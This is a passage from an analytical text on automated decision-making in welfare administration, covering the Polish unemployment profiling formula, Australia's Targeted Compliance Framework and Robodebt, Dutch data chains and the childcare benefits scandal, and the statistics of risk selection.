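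Whether this contradicts the theory depends partly on who counts as a designer. If only programmers and statisticians count, discretion mostly went elsewhere. If the managers who direct them also count, the ministry officials were designers too, and the theory was right that designers would gain discretion but wrong that the executive would lose it. The statistician's task was narrow, but adjustments meant to improve a reliability measure could still move people across a cut-off.

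Parliament clearly lost influence, since it passed the statute without knowing about the planned proportions. Most caseworkers did too, since they had to use questions that only a few of their colleagues had helped to write.

Technical staff seem to gain discretion where both the law and their managers leave choices open. Developers at the CJIB, the Dutch fine-collection agency, have no say in the amount of a speeding fine, but they have more freedom in designing the process, down to whether a penalty notice gives a telephone number.

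At the Dutch tax administration, selection rules determine which returns an official examines. Data analysts who help write these rules can therefore affect who faces questions without changing anyone's obligations under tax law.

Private vendors can also gain influence when an agency buys a finished system, because the supplier may already have chosen the categories and weights. No outside company chose the points in the Polish system, because the ministry developed the questionnaire and formula itself, probably to save money. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that agencies and the public have little say in the design of machine-learning systems that government acquires through ordinary purchasing. An agency that wants changes needs staff who understand the system and a contract that obliges the supplier to make them.

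The Polish case shows that ministers can keep their power when casework is automated. Automation may even suit them, especially when the system is simple enough for their own staff to design and they can keep it secret.

### When nobody writes the weights

People chose every number in the Polish formula. In machine learning, designers supply data about past cases, and a training procedure finds weights that fit the data. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and if the model is complex, the rule may be hard for anyone to explain.

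Many employment services use predictive models, though not all use machine learning. The models typically estimate how likely a person is to stay unemployed beyond a certain time. An agency can check such a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. If speaking no foreign language made little difference to finding work, a model trained on real outcomes would probably give it little weight. The Polish formula was not checked against outcomes in this way.

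Designers of a predictive model still choose the outcome to predict, the past cases to learn from and the facts to include. They also set the cut-offs, and the Polish ministry could have imposed its 20–60–20 split on a predictive model just as easily. A good prediction also does not settle the legal question. The Polish statute was about giving people appropriate help, and someone who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time may still gain nothing from training.

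The larger difference between written scoring rules and learned weights is in how the code is linked to the law. When officials write a scoring rule, a citizen or a court can ask them why an answer counts 7 points against someone. The reason may be poor, as it was in Poland, but someone chose the number and can defend or change it. The only explanation for a learned weight may be that it fitted the past cases.

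Changes in the law are also harder to build into a learned model than into written rules. Some legal scholars warn that designers cannot insert a new statute or court ruling directly. They may have to retrain the model, and any past decisions by officials that it learned from will have followed the old law. Designers can add written rules around the model, such as one that sends certain cases to an official, but someone has to realise that the change in the law calls for them.

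### One word in Australian law

Even written rules can diverge from the law. In April 2022 the Australian parliament replaced "must" with "may" in a provision about cancelling unemployment payments, but the software continued to work as it had before the change.

The provision belongs to the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018 to penalise people who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. Outside companies called employment services providers set most people's tasks. Those who collect enough demerit points enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends their payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits,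 carries out the penalties.

Under the original law, officials had to reduce or cancel the payment if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. The amendment gave them discretion by also requiring them to consider whether the penalty was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but came in later the same day.

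The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) confirmed that officials never used this discretion. They still judged whether a person had a reasonable excuse, but as soon as they recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment without giving them a chance to decide against it. Nor did officials consider whether to cancel on their own initiative. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

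The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 such decisions, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused these cancellations in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, but on average 16 percent of those using the main employment service.

The mistake began during the drafting of the law. DEWR saw the amendment as legal support for what it was already doing, so it planned no changes to its procedures. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would involve and said it was "critically important" to discuss this, but then accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change in practice.

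Later checks did not catch the error either. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, the working instructions behind the code. This test could not show whether those rules still matched the law. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising on a different matter. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but let the cancellations continue for several more months.

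Unlike in Poland, nobody seems to have planned this shift of discretion. Parliament gave officials a choice, but a system design from 2018 kept them from making it. If each provision had been linked precisely to its code, as Bench-Capon and Coenen had recommended, someone might have found the automatic cancellation when the wording changed. But the link would have helped only if DEWR had accepted that the new word required a new procedure.

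The software had wider problems. In June 2025 a review for the department by the consulting firm Deloitte found that the program's logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law. Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about 873,000 Australian dollars in compensation. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to prove the harm from the government's error.

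Later that month, DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that human decision-makers would consider people's circumstances before reducing or cancelling payments for missed obligations. The department also planned to remove automated processes "where required by law", which left open how much automation would stay. The government set aside A$44 million for the repairs, the new decision-makers and some of the compensation, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

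DEWR's secretary announced in October 2026 that powers to cancel payments would return on 26 October. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says the government used these rules to cancel more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause. If so, the rules account for far more cancellations than those the Ombudsman found unlawful.

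The Point (2026) reported in *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* that the penalties resumed despite welfare groups' warnings about unresolved legal concerns. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026), which campaigns against the penalties, claims that the restored powers allow the government to cancel payments without human oversight. If it is right, DEWR has brought back at least some cancellations without the human decision-makers it promised.

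## How data from other agencies settles the facts of a case

In the Australian payment cancellations, the software applied a rule that no longer matched the law, but even a correct rule gives the wrong result if the facts are wrong. Caseworkers once established many facts themselves. An automated agency often takes them from another agency's database, and its staff may be unable to change them.

### From payslip to benefit

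A data chain is a series of agencies in which one agency's output becomes another's input. Zouridis and colleagues followed a Dutch chain that starts with employers and ends with agencies that pay means-tested benefits, which depend on a person's income:

1. The employer's payroll software calculates and withholds the wage tax, and the employer reports the figures for each employee.
2. The figures reach the tax administration through the Employee Insurance Agency, a social security body.
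3. The tax administration fills them in on the employee's tax return. The employee checks the return, corrects it if necessary and signs it digitally.
4. The decision on the return, which a computer usually makes, settles both the tax and the person's official income. The income then goes into a national database.
5. Agencies that pay means-tested benefits take the income from the database and use it in their own calculations.

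This saves people from proving their income to each agency separately and makes agencies less likely to work from conflicting figures. But the chain relies heavily on the employee's check in the third step, and many people never make it. According to Zouridis and colleagues, about 3.5 million people pay wage tax without having to file a return, and their income goes into the database without this check.

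A decision can also depend on more than one chain of data. When SVB, the Dutch child benefit agency, decides that a parent is entitled to child benefit, it notifies the agency that pays the income-dependent supplement. That agency's computers then start preparing an application. The family's supplement therefore depends on both a birth record from the municipality and an employer's payroll.

### Correcting a mistake at the end of the chain

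Suppose an employer reports €34,000 for a woman who earned €24,000, and she signs her return without noticing. Months later, a caseworker at a benefits agency sees her payslips and realises the figure is wrong. An official in the old student grant department could have used the lower amount, but this caseworker's agency has to use the income that the tax administration has already settled. Even if the caseworker could change the figure in the agency's own file, the national database would stay the same and other agencies would go on using the wrong income. The woman has to go back to her employer and the tax administration to have it corrected.

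Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies usually copy incoming data into their records without checking it. The agencies expect citizens to report errors, and see this as a way of improving the data. But the procedure for correcting a record does not always work, and a person may not know which agency the mistake came from.

Correcting the source data may not correct earlier decisions based on it. The law often lets an agency correct a decision retroactively, but many computer systems cannot easily do this. In the Dutch systems, a decision might be stored as a two-digit code. If the agency later withdrew the decision, staff could not delete the code and could only add a note saying it was wrong. A caseworker can read the note, but software that checks only the code will miss it.

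By then, other agencies may have based their own decisions on the withdrawn one, so a full correction would mean recalculating those as well. A disruption at one agency can also temporarily halt work at another. The age of the systems makes these problems harder to deal with. Programmers had added to the Dutch child benefit and tax systems for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

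Unlike the Dutch systems, which kept a decision that the agency had withdrawn, the British Universal Credit system removes the claimant's record of the earlier decision. When DWP changes an award, the new payment statement overwrites the old one in the claimant's online account. *You reap what you code* (2024), published by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), points out that claimants then cannot compare the two decisions to see what changed.

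### One word with two meanings

Data can also be accurate but unsuitable for its new purpose. Dutch legislators have harmonised some definitions so that agencies can share data, but where definitions still differ, agencies reuse data that means approximately the same thing. One agency may define "income" as a year's taxable earnings, while another defines it as the money someone had to live on last month.

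Griffiths (2024) explains in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* that Britain's Universal Credit adjusts automatically each month to the pay that employers report. The reports show when people received their wages, which may not be when they earned them. If an employer pays one month's wages a few days early, two months' pay can fall within a single assessment period. The claimant's benefit then drops, although the job and the wage are the same.

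*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the British government considered it too expensive to rebuild Universal Credit to avoid this mismatch. The cost became a reason to keep a rule that harmed some claimants.

Someone has to decide that two figures are similar enough to link. Zouridis and colleagues found that IT developers have a large say in which systems to connect and which data to use, although a minister or senior manager must formally approve a new link. In Australia, benefits officials decided that a yearly figure could be used in place of fortnightly ones.

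### How Robodebt turned correct data into false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The benefits depended on people's earnings in each fortnight, which they had to report. DHS took each person's annual earnings from tax office records, divided them evenly across the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who did not explain it adequately received a debt.

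Dan is an invented casual worker, and the benefit rates in his example are simplified. He earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, then earns nothing in the other 13 and claims benefit. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each.

| Each fortnight on benefit | With Dan's actual earnings | With averaged earnings |
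|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings above A$100 | A$0 | A$900 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to A$5,850, but Dan owes nothing. His employer reported his pay correctly, the tax office recorded it correctly, and he truthfully told DHS that he had no earnings.

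Averaging would not have harmed someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. According to Carney, the government already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable earnings.

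### Removing the check

DHS had compared its records with tax data before Robodebt, but a mismatch only led to an inquiry. Staff asked the employer, the recipient or both what the person had earned and when. Departmental policy allowed averaging only when neither could provide the information.

This took time, and DHS could review only about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases a year. The tax data for 2013–14 produced mismatches for about 260,000 people. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, DHS staff began looking in 2014 for a way to deal with the rest. They proposed to stop checking with employers and let recipients correct the figures online. Under one early version of the plan, DHS would apply the tax data if the recipient did nothing.

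The change moved the burden of proof from the agency, which would normally have to show that a debt existed, to Robodebt recipients, who had to disprove it. Some of the supposed overpayments went back to 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from a job that had ended years earlier. If they could not find them, DHS treated the average as fact. It could then take the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds or bank accounts.

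Carney, citing the inquiry, puts the new pace at 20,000 debts a week, up from 20,000 a year when staff calculated them. Much of the increase came from leaving out the one step where an employee would have discovered that Dan was out of work for half the year.

### Warnings before and after the launch

Staff raised the risk of wrong debts long before the scheme started. In July 2014 a DHS lawyer, worried about the accuracy of the amounts, suggested that letters should mention a "possible debt" without giving a figure. The manager developing the idea replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official later recalled a consensus that inaccurate debts were an existing risk and that internal review and appeals dealt with it effectively, which meant DHS would rely on recipients to find the errors one at a time.

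In December 2014 an internal DHS summary covering almost 867,000 records showed that averaging increased the debts by 13 percent. That month, the checklist for a draft proposal recorded that someone had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about the checklist.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. A Cabinet committee received the proposal in March and approved it. By then the proposal no longer mentioned averaging, and it stated that legislation was unnecessary and that the method of assessing income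 would not change.

Such a proposal was politically attractive. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether averaging was accurate and legal. DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

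### Rulings that did not stop the scheme

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in many cases that averaging could not prove a debt. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but DHS kept using the method on everyone else.

Carney argues that the government avoided appealing against the tribunal's first-level rulings to keep the public from learning of them. Very few debts reached the tribunal. Carney estimates that only one in 2,000 was reviewed outside the department. This estimate is unusually well founded because it draws on a manual search of debt files, made for the public inquiry, to find the tribunal cases that involved averaging.

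The scheme stopped only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaging. Later that month the Federal Court held in *Amato v Commonwealth* that there had been no adequate evidence for such a debt. The government later cancelled the existing debts and promised to refund what people had paid.

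The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment on compensation, puts the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, affecting about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, drawing on the public inquiry, reports 526,000 people and 794,000 debts, but almost the same dollar total.

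### What the inquiries found

A new government set up that inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), in August 2022. The commission's report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that the plan involved averaging but did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed.

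Several of its 57 recommendations concern the points where the older checks had failed. It told the government to obtain legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefits agency. It also recommended that frontline staff have a say when the agency designs new programmes, that senior officials hear about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

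The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which reported in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. They were Mark Withnell, a DHS manager who had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, the DSS official who had misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

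### Compensation so far

In 2022 the government distributed about A$112 million under a first class action settlement. The Royal Commission then revealed documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, including evidence about what officials knew, and two recipients tried to reopen the case. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

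People who paid money towards an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any harm. Those who paid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if the debt contributed to the death. People whose debts were based on pay details they provided in response to the first letter receive nothing, because those debts did not rely on averaging.

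According to Services Australia's page *New robodebt class action settlement* (last updated October 2026), the law firm running the settlement expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Some recipients will be paid more than a decade after they received their first letter.

Robodebt compensation could have reduced people's benefits if the system had counted it as income. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* announced changes to the law to prevent this. Recipients still have to report changes in their savings, which could affect their benefits.

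### Power in the connections

Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak, who study Dutch public administration, argue that power lies in the information infrastructure, meaning the registers, definitions and links that agencies share. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) applies this idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018), an earlier article on the national population register, introduced the related image of its title. Nouws and colleagues (2022) explain the "digital cage" as rigid algorithms and data systems through which automation creates its own reality.

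*The Digital Cage*, Widlak's talk about a book written with Peeters, gives the example of Esther, a model citizen whose job often takes her abroad. She ends up without a vote, a parking permit or most of her other entitlements. These all depend on her official residence, so one change in a register can affect her dealings with agencies that have never looked at her case. Widlak argued that the government no longer knows who uses its shared data or what a mistake in a register will cause.

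In the system-level thesis of Bovens and Zouridis, discretion moves from caseworkers to the designers of an agency's software. In an infrastructure-level bureaucracy, each agency's designers may control their own system, but no single designer oversees the combined result. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since Zouridis and colleagues also recognised that developers gain discretion when they connect systems. But the difference affects where to look for a remedy. A legislature or court can try to control designers if they hold the power, but controlling each agency separately may not be enough if the harm comes from how several systems fit together.

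Adelmant and Raso (2025), in *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, find a similar spread of responsibility in Universal Credit. Each person or organisation in the chain handles part of the decision, such as entering or interpreting data. An employer who reports a wage may never think of this as helping to decide a benefit claim, although the payment depends on the figure reported.

Robodebt depended on linked data, but it only partly supports Peeters and Widlak's claim, because blaming the infrastructure would make officials' deliberate choices look accidental. DHS officials chose to average the tax data and drop the check with employers, and DSS lawyers told them that the law might not allow it. Investigators could later name the people who kept this advice from Cabinet and the Ombudsman.

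Esther's case fits the claim better. Each agency may have had a sensible reason to take her address from the register, and none had to consider what would happen to her when all the others did the same. She would need someone with the authority to correct the register and make every agency that had relied on it reconsider its decision. Stricter control of any one agency's designers would not help her much.

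## How software selects the cases that officials examine

Esther lost most of her entitlements without any official looking at her case as a whole. Agencies that handle millions of cases can examine only a few by hand, and using rules or scores to choose which ones is called risk selection. The Dutch tax administration selects income tax returns with fixed rules. Other agencies use models trained on past cases.

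Typically, the software gives every case a score. Officials receive the cases above a set threshold, or work down from the top of the list as time allows. The software decides the rest. Officials may be free to decide their cases as they see fit, but they don't choose which ones they receive, and they know that each was selected because something about it looked wrong.

### Why most flagged claims can be fine

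Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are seriously wrong. Its software flags 5,000 claims and catches half of the wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not seriously wrong | 4,500 | 94,500 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The software helps the agency find wrong claims, since officials who picked 5,000 claims at random could expect to find only 50 wrong ones. Yet nine in ten of the flagged claimants have done nothing seriously wrong. This is because sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so the software flags many sound claims even though it flags only about 4.5 percent of them.

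The share of flagged claims that are wrong depends on three numbers:

share wrong = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong (0.01). The software catches a share *s* of the wrong claims (0.5) and wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct ones (about 0.045). The result is about 0.10, meaning that about 10 percent of the flagged claims are wrong. If 5 percent of all claims were wrong, about 37 percent of the claims flagged by the same software would be wrong. An agency that overestimates how common fraud is will therefore trust its flags too much.

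Lowering the threshold would catch more wrong claims but also send more sound ones to officials. Whoever sets it decides how many people with sound claims should face a check for each error found, which in this example is nine.

Officials do not see the 500 wrong claims that the software missed. The agency can estimate their number by checking a random sample of unflagged claims, but only about one in 190 unflagged claims is wrong, so 1,000 checks would find around five. Without such checks, officials learn only about the kinds of claims the software already flags. A new model trained on their findings would learn from the same skewed sample.

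### The Dutch childcare model

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, depending on the parents' income, and parents receive it in advance. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme, according to the authority's report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

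Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax administration, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose applications for manual checks. The model had one version for childcare benefit and another for rent benefit. The finance ministry explained how they worked in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

Each month, before payments went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent were below 0.2. Caseworkers checked the applications with the highest scores, and how many they checked depended on available staff. Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, point out that "high risk" was therefore relative. Even if every application had been correct, some would still have had the highest scores.

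Toeslagen's staff chose the possible indicators and trained the model on thousands of examples of correct and incorrect applications. At first, most of these came from earlier manual checks. Later examples included applications that the model had selected, although Toeslagen also added some random ones. Training determined how much each indicator affected the score. For example, officials had often found errors where parents paid only a small part of the childcare bill, so a small contribution raised the score.

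Other indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. An official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, adds how often the applicant had moved house and how many people were registered at the address.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Toeslagen included the indicator partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, and partly because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, after it stopped helping to predict errors.

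The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) later imposed a €2.75 million fine on the finance minister for breaches of data protection law.

The data protection authority found that the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality simply as Dutch. Many accounts of the scandal, including *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), state instead that the model counted a second nationality against people. The confusion may have arisen because Toeslagen kept unnecessary records of second nationalities and used applicants' nationality in separate investigations of organised fraud.

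Removing nationality did not make the model neutral. Among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit in late 2019, people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with an income below €20,000 were all over-represented. The Ministerie van Financiën attributed part of this to low-income families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. The model also used income and having a partner as indicators, so these could still affect the score after nationality was removed.

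### What caseworkers knew about a flagged case

Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parents for documents if something seemed wrong. Hiding the score might have protected their judgement, as Canada's immigration department hopes to do for its visa officers. But a caseworker who did not know that a long journey to the childcare centre had raised the score would not know to ask the parents about it. Caseworkers also could not tell when the model had picked someone for a bad reason.

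Selection also affected applicants before anyone opened their file. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Parents who had asked for an increase kept getting the old amount in the meantime. Toeslagen could wrongly cut the benefit if they did not send the documents or if it failed to record them properly.

Giest and Klievink studied sworn testimony from 13 parliamentary hearings. One witness said of flagged parents, "You treat them from the start as: they may well have committed fraud." Parents had to prove that they had done nothing wrong, and caseworkers found it hard to act on their own impression that a parent had made an honest mistake. Many of the witnesses were managers or politicians, so their testimony is indirect evidence of how caseworkers thought. The testimony also concerns a separate anti-fraud team, whose suspicions reached the same caseworkers.

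Caseworkers handled about 26,000 selected cases involving childcare benefit. They stopped the benefit in 39 percent, reduced it in 24 percent, left it unchanged in 30 percent and raised it in 7 percent, so they did not treat every flag as proof. But they could stop a benefit because a document was missing, so these figures mix errors that the model found with harm that the check itself caused. The figures may therefore overstate how much more often the model was right than the software in the earlier example. The model then learned from the results of such checks.

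Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe describe a second loop in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. The tax administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. The administration's risk models sent caseworkers new information about anyone on the list, and until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test the models.

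The same mark could also mean different things to different offices. Caseworkers used a box labelled "1x1" for people whose cases needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud, so they could treat these people as fraudsters without seeing a risk score. Proven fraud ruled out a personal payment plan.

In 2021 Toeslagen tried a different approach on 500 applications for rent benefit. It selected cases using fixed indicators, such as three changes of rent in quick succession, and told both the caseworker and the applicant why. A caseworker can then offer help with a likely mistake instead of searching the whole file for one.

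### The all-or-nothing rule

Small mistakes became ruinous because of how Toeslagen recovered money. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers €9,000. The parents must pay the other €1,000, but they can document only €800 of that. Toeslagen held that parents who had not paid their full share had no right to any benefit, so it reclaimed the whole €9,000 when it could have reclaimed only the missing €200. Many families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

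The benefits law had no hardship clause for cases like this. According to Bouwmeester, the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had warned that such a clause was crucial to prevent "grave injustices". The government left it out, and parliament passed the law.

The Council of State is also the highest administrative court, and in that role it supported the strict approach for years, overruling lower courts that had read the law more leniently. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed Toeslagen to reclaim less than the full amount, and that the consequences for parents should not be disproportionate. The law had not changed, so Toeslagen could have reclaimed less much earlier if it or the court had read the law differently.

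### Warnings that stopped on the way up

van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026), in *Overlooking the obvious*, identify three occasions when officials could have changed course. The first came mainly in 2012 and 2013, after a fraud investigation into a childcare provider called Appelbloesem. Toeslagen had reclaimed the entire benefit from its customers. Members of parliament, childcare associations and journalists protested, but officials concluded that the law only needed a better explanation.

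In 2014 another provider, De Parel, raised the same problem. Some tax officials wanted to reclaim only the contributions parents had failed to pay. The rule stayed after discussions with the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the law, because officials did not want to suggest that childcare was free.

The third chance came in 2017, when the National Ombudsman and an internal investigation both concluded that the tax administration had acted reprehensibly and that parents should receive compensation. Managers treated the matter as an isolated incident, and the administration kept reclaiming benefits from parents.

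Van der Heijden and Kuipers blame the way the organisations worked. Ministries expected the anti-fraud teams to bring in money. Tax officials thought their job was to carry out the law, while policy officials at the social affairs ministry saw the hardship as an implementation problem. Warnings from the tax administration could enter that ministry only at the fourth level of its hierarchy, and each level could filter them out. Tax officials reported a "tummy ache" about the recoveries, but a former state secretary testified that no memo mentioning it had reached the top.

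This explains why a minister might not have known how serious the problem was, but it does not make the inaction an accident, because officials considered a fairer rule in 2014 and decided against it.

### How much of the harm came from the software

Toeslagen was already reclaiming whole benefits in the Appelbloesem case before it introduced the risk model. Under a proportional rule, the family in the example would have owed €200, with or without the model. The size of the debts therefore came mainly from the law and from how Toeslagen and the court interpreted it. Managers continued the practice after they knew its consequences.

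After the Bulgarian fraud, parliament added to the pressure by unanimously passing a tougher anti-fraud law within about six months. The Council of State had warned that such speed could prevent careful scrutiny.

The model mainly helped choose who went through this system, and it chose a disproportionate number of poor parents and single parents. A missing receipt could cost them their entire allowance. Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance and the money that the checks brought in, but hardly considered whom the model selected until late 2019.

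Bouwmeester overstates the software's role in describing the affair as an anti-fraud policy based on an algorithm that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The model never decided whether anyone was entitled to benefits, and investigations of childcare providers also brought parents under suspicion. Bouwmeester's analysis of parliament and the courts better explains why the harm was so severe and lasted so long.

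### Inquiries and compensation

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry in 2024 criticised the cabinet, parliament, government agencies and courts. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that the inquiry also blamed politicians and journalists for encouraging one another to demand tougher measures. Marriages broke up, families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected parents.

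The government at first expected to compensate several thousand parents. By June 2026, 44,000 had received money, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article, citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that at least 20,000 of them were not victims and received €30,000 or more each.

The dispute concerns parents who said that Toeslagen had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials had records showing that many had received one, but the government, which had earlier presumed that parents were at fault, assumed that the records were incomplete and believed the parents. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not establish the number without reassessing every file.

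### Fraud models in other agencies

Michigan went further than the Netherlands by using software to determine fraud as well as to look for it. Giest and Klievink describe MiDAS, a system that the state's unemployment agency introduced in the 2010s. It sent claimants suspected of fraud an online questionnaire with ready-made answers. Some answers led to an automatic finding of fraud, as did failing to reply within ten days. The system made about 48,000 accusations, five times as many as its predecessor. Bouwmeester puts the number of false accusations at 34,000.

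For fraud cases, Michigan's experience is a reason to doubt Bovens and Zouridis's suggestion that full automation might be safer than software that supports only part of a decision. The facts in these cases are often in dispute, and someone's silence may have an innocent explanation.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used its Advances Model since about 2022 to score new requests for an advance on Universal Credit. The model was trained on past fraudulent claims, and staff review requests that score above a threshold. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that DWP's own fairness analyses found statistically significant disparities in both referrals for review and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was part of a couple.

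Such disparities do not prove discrimination, because fraud may be more common in some groups than in others. But they could also arise if investigators had looked harder at some groups in the past, because they would have found more fraud there and a model trained on their findings would select the same groups again. To distinguish between these explanations, DWP would need results from claims it had checked at random.

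DWP also scores every housing benefit recipient for the likely accuracy of their award and sends local authorities a list of cases to review. Outsiders know little about most of these systems. In September 2025 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had nine automated tools used in welfare administration on its register and rated none of them highly transparent. For tools like these, the public often cannot do even a simple calculation like the one for the 100,000 claims.

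The Dutch tax administration also faces doubts about its current selection methods, which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom discusses in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The news site Follow the Money had reported that the data protection authority considered more than 50 of the administration's algorithms illegal, including some used to check tax returns. The administration called this exaggerated because the authority had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the law. Bits of Freedom reports that about half of them lacked a proper justification.

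## What caseworkers can still influence

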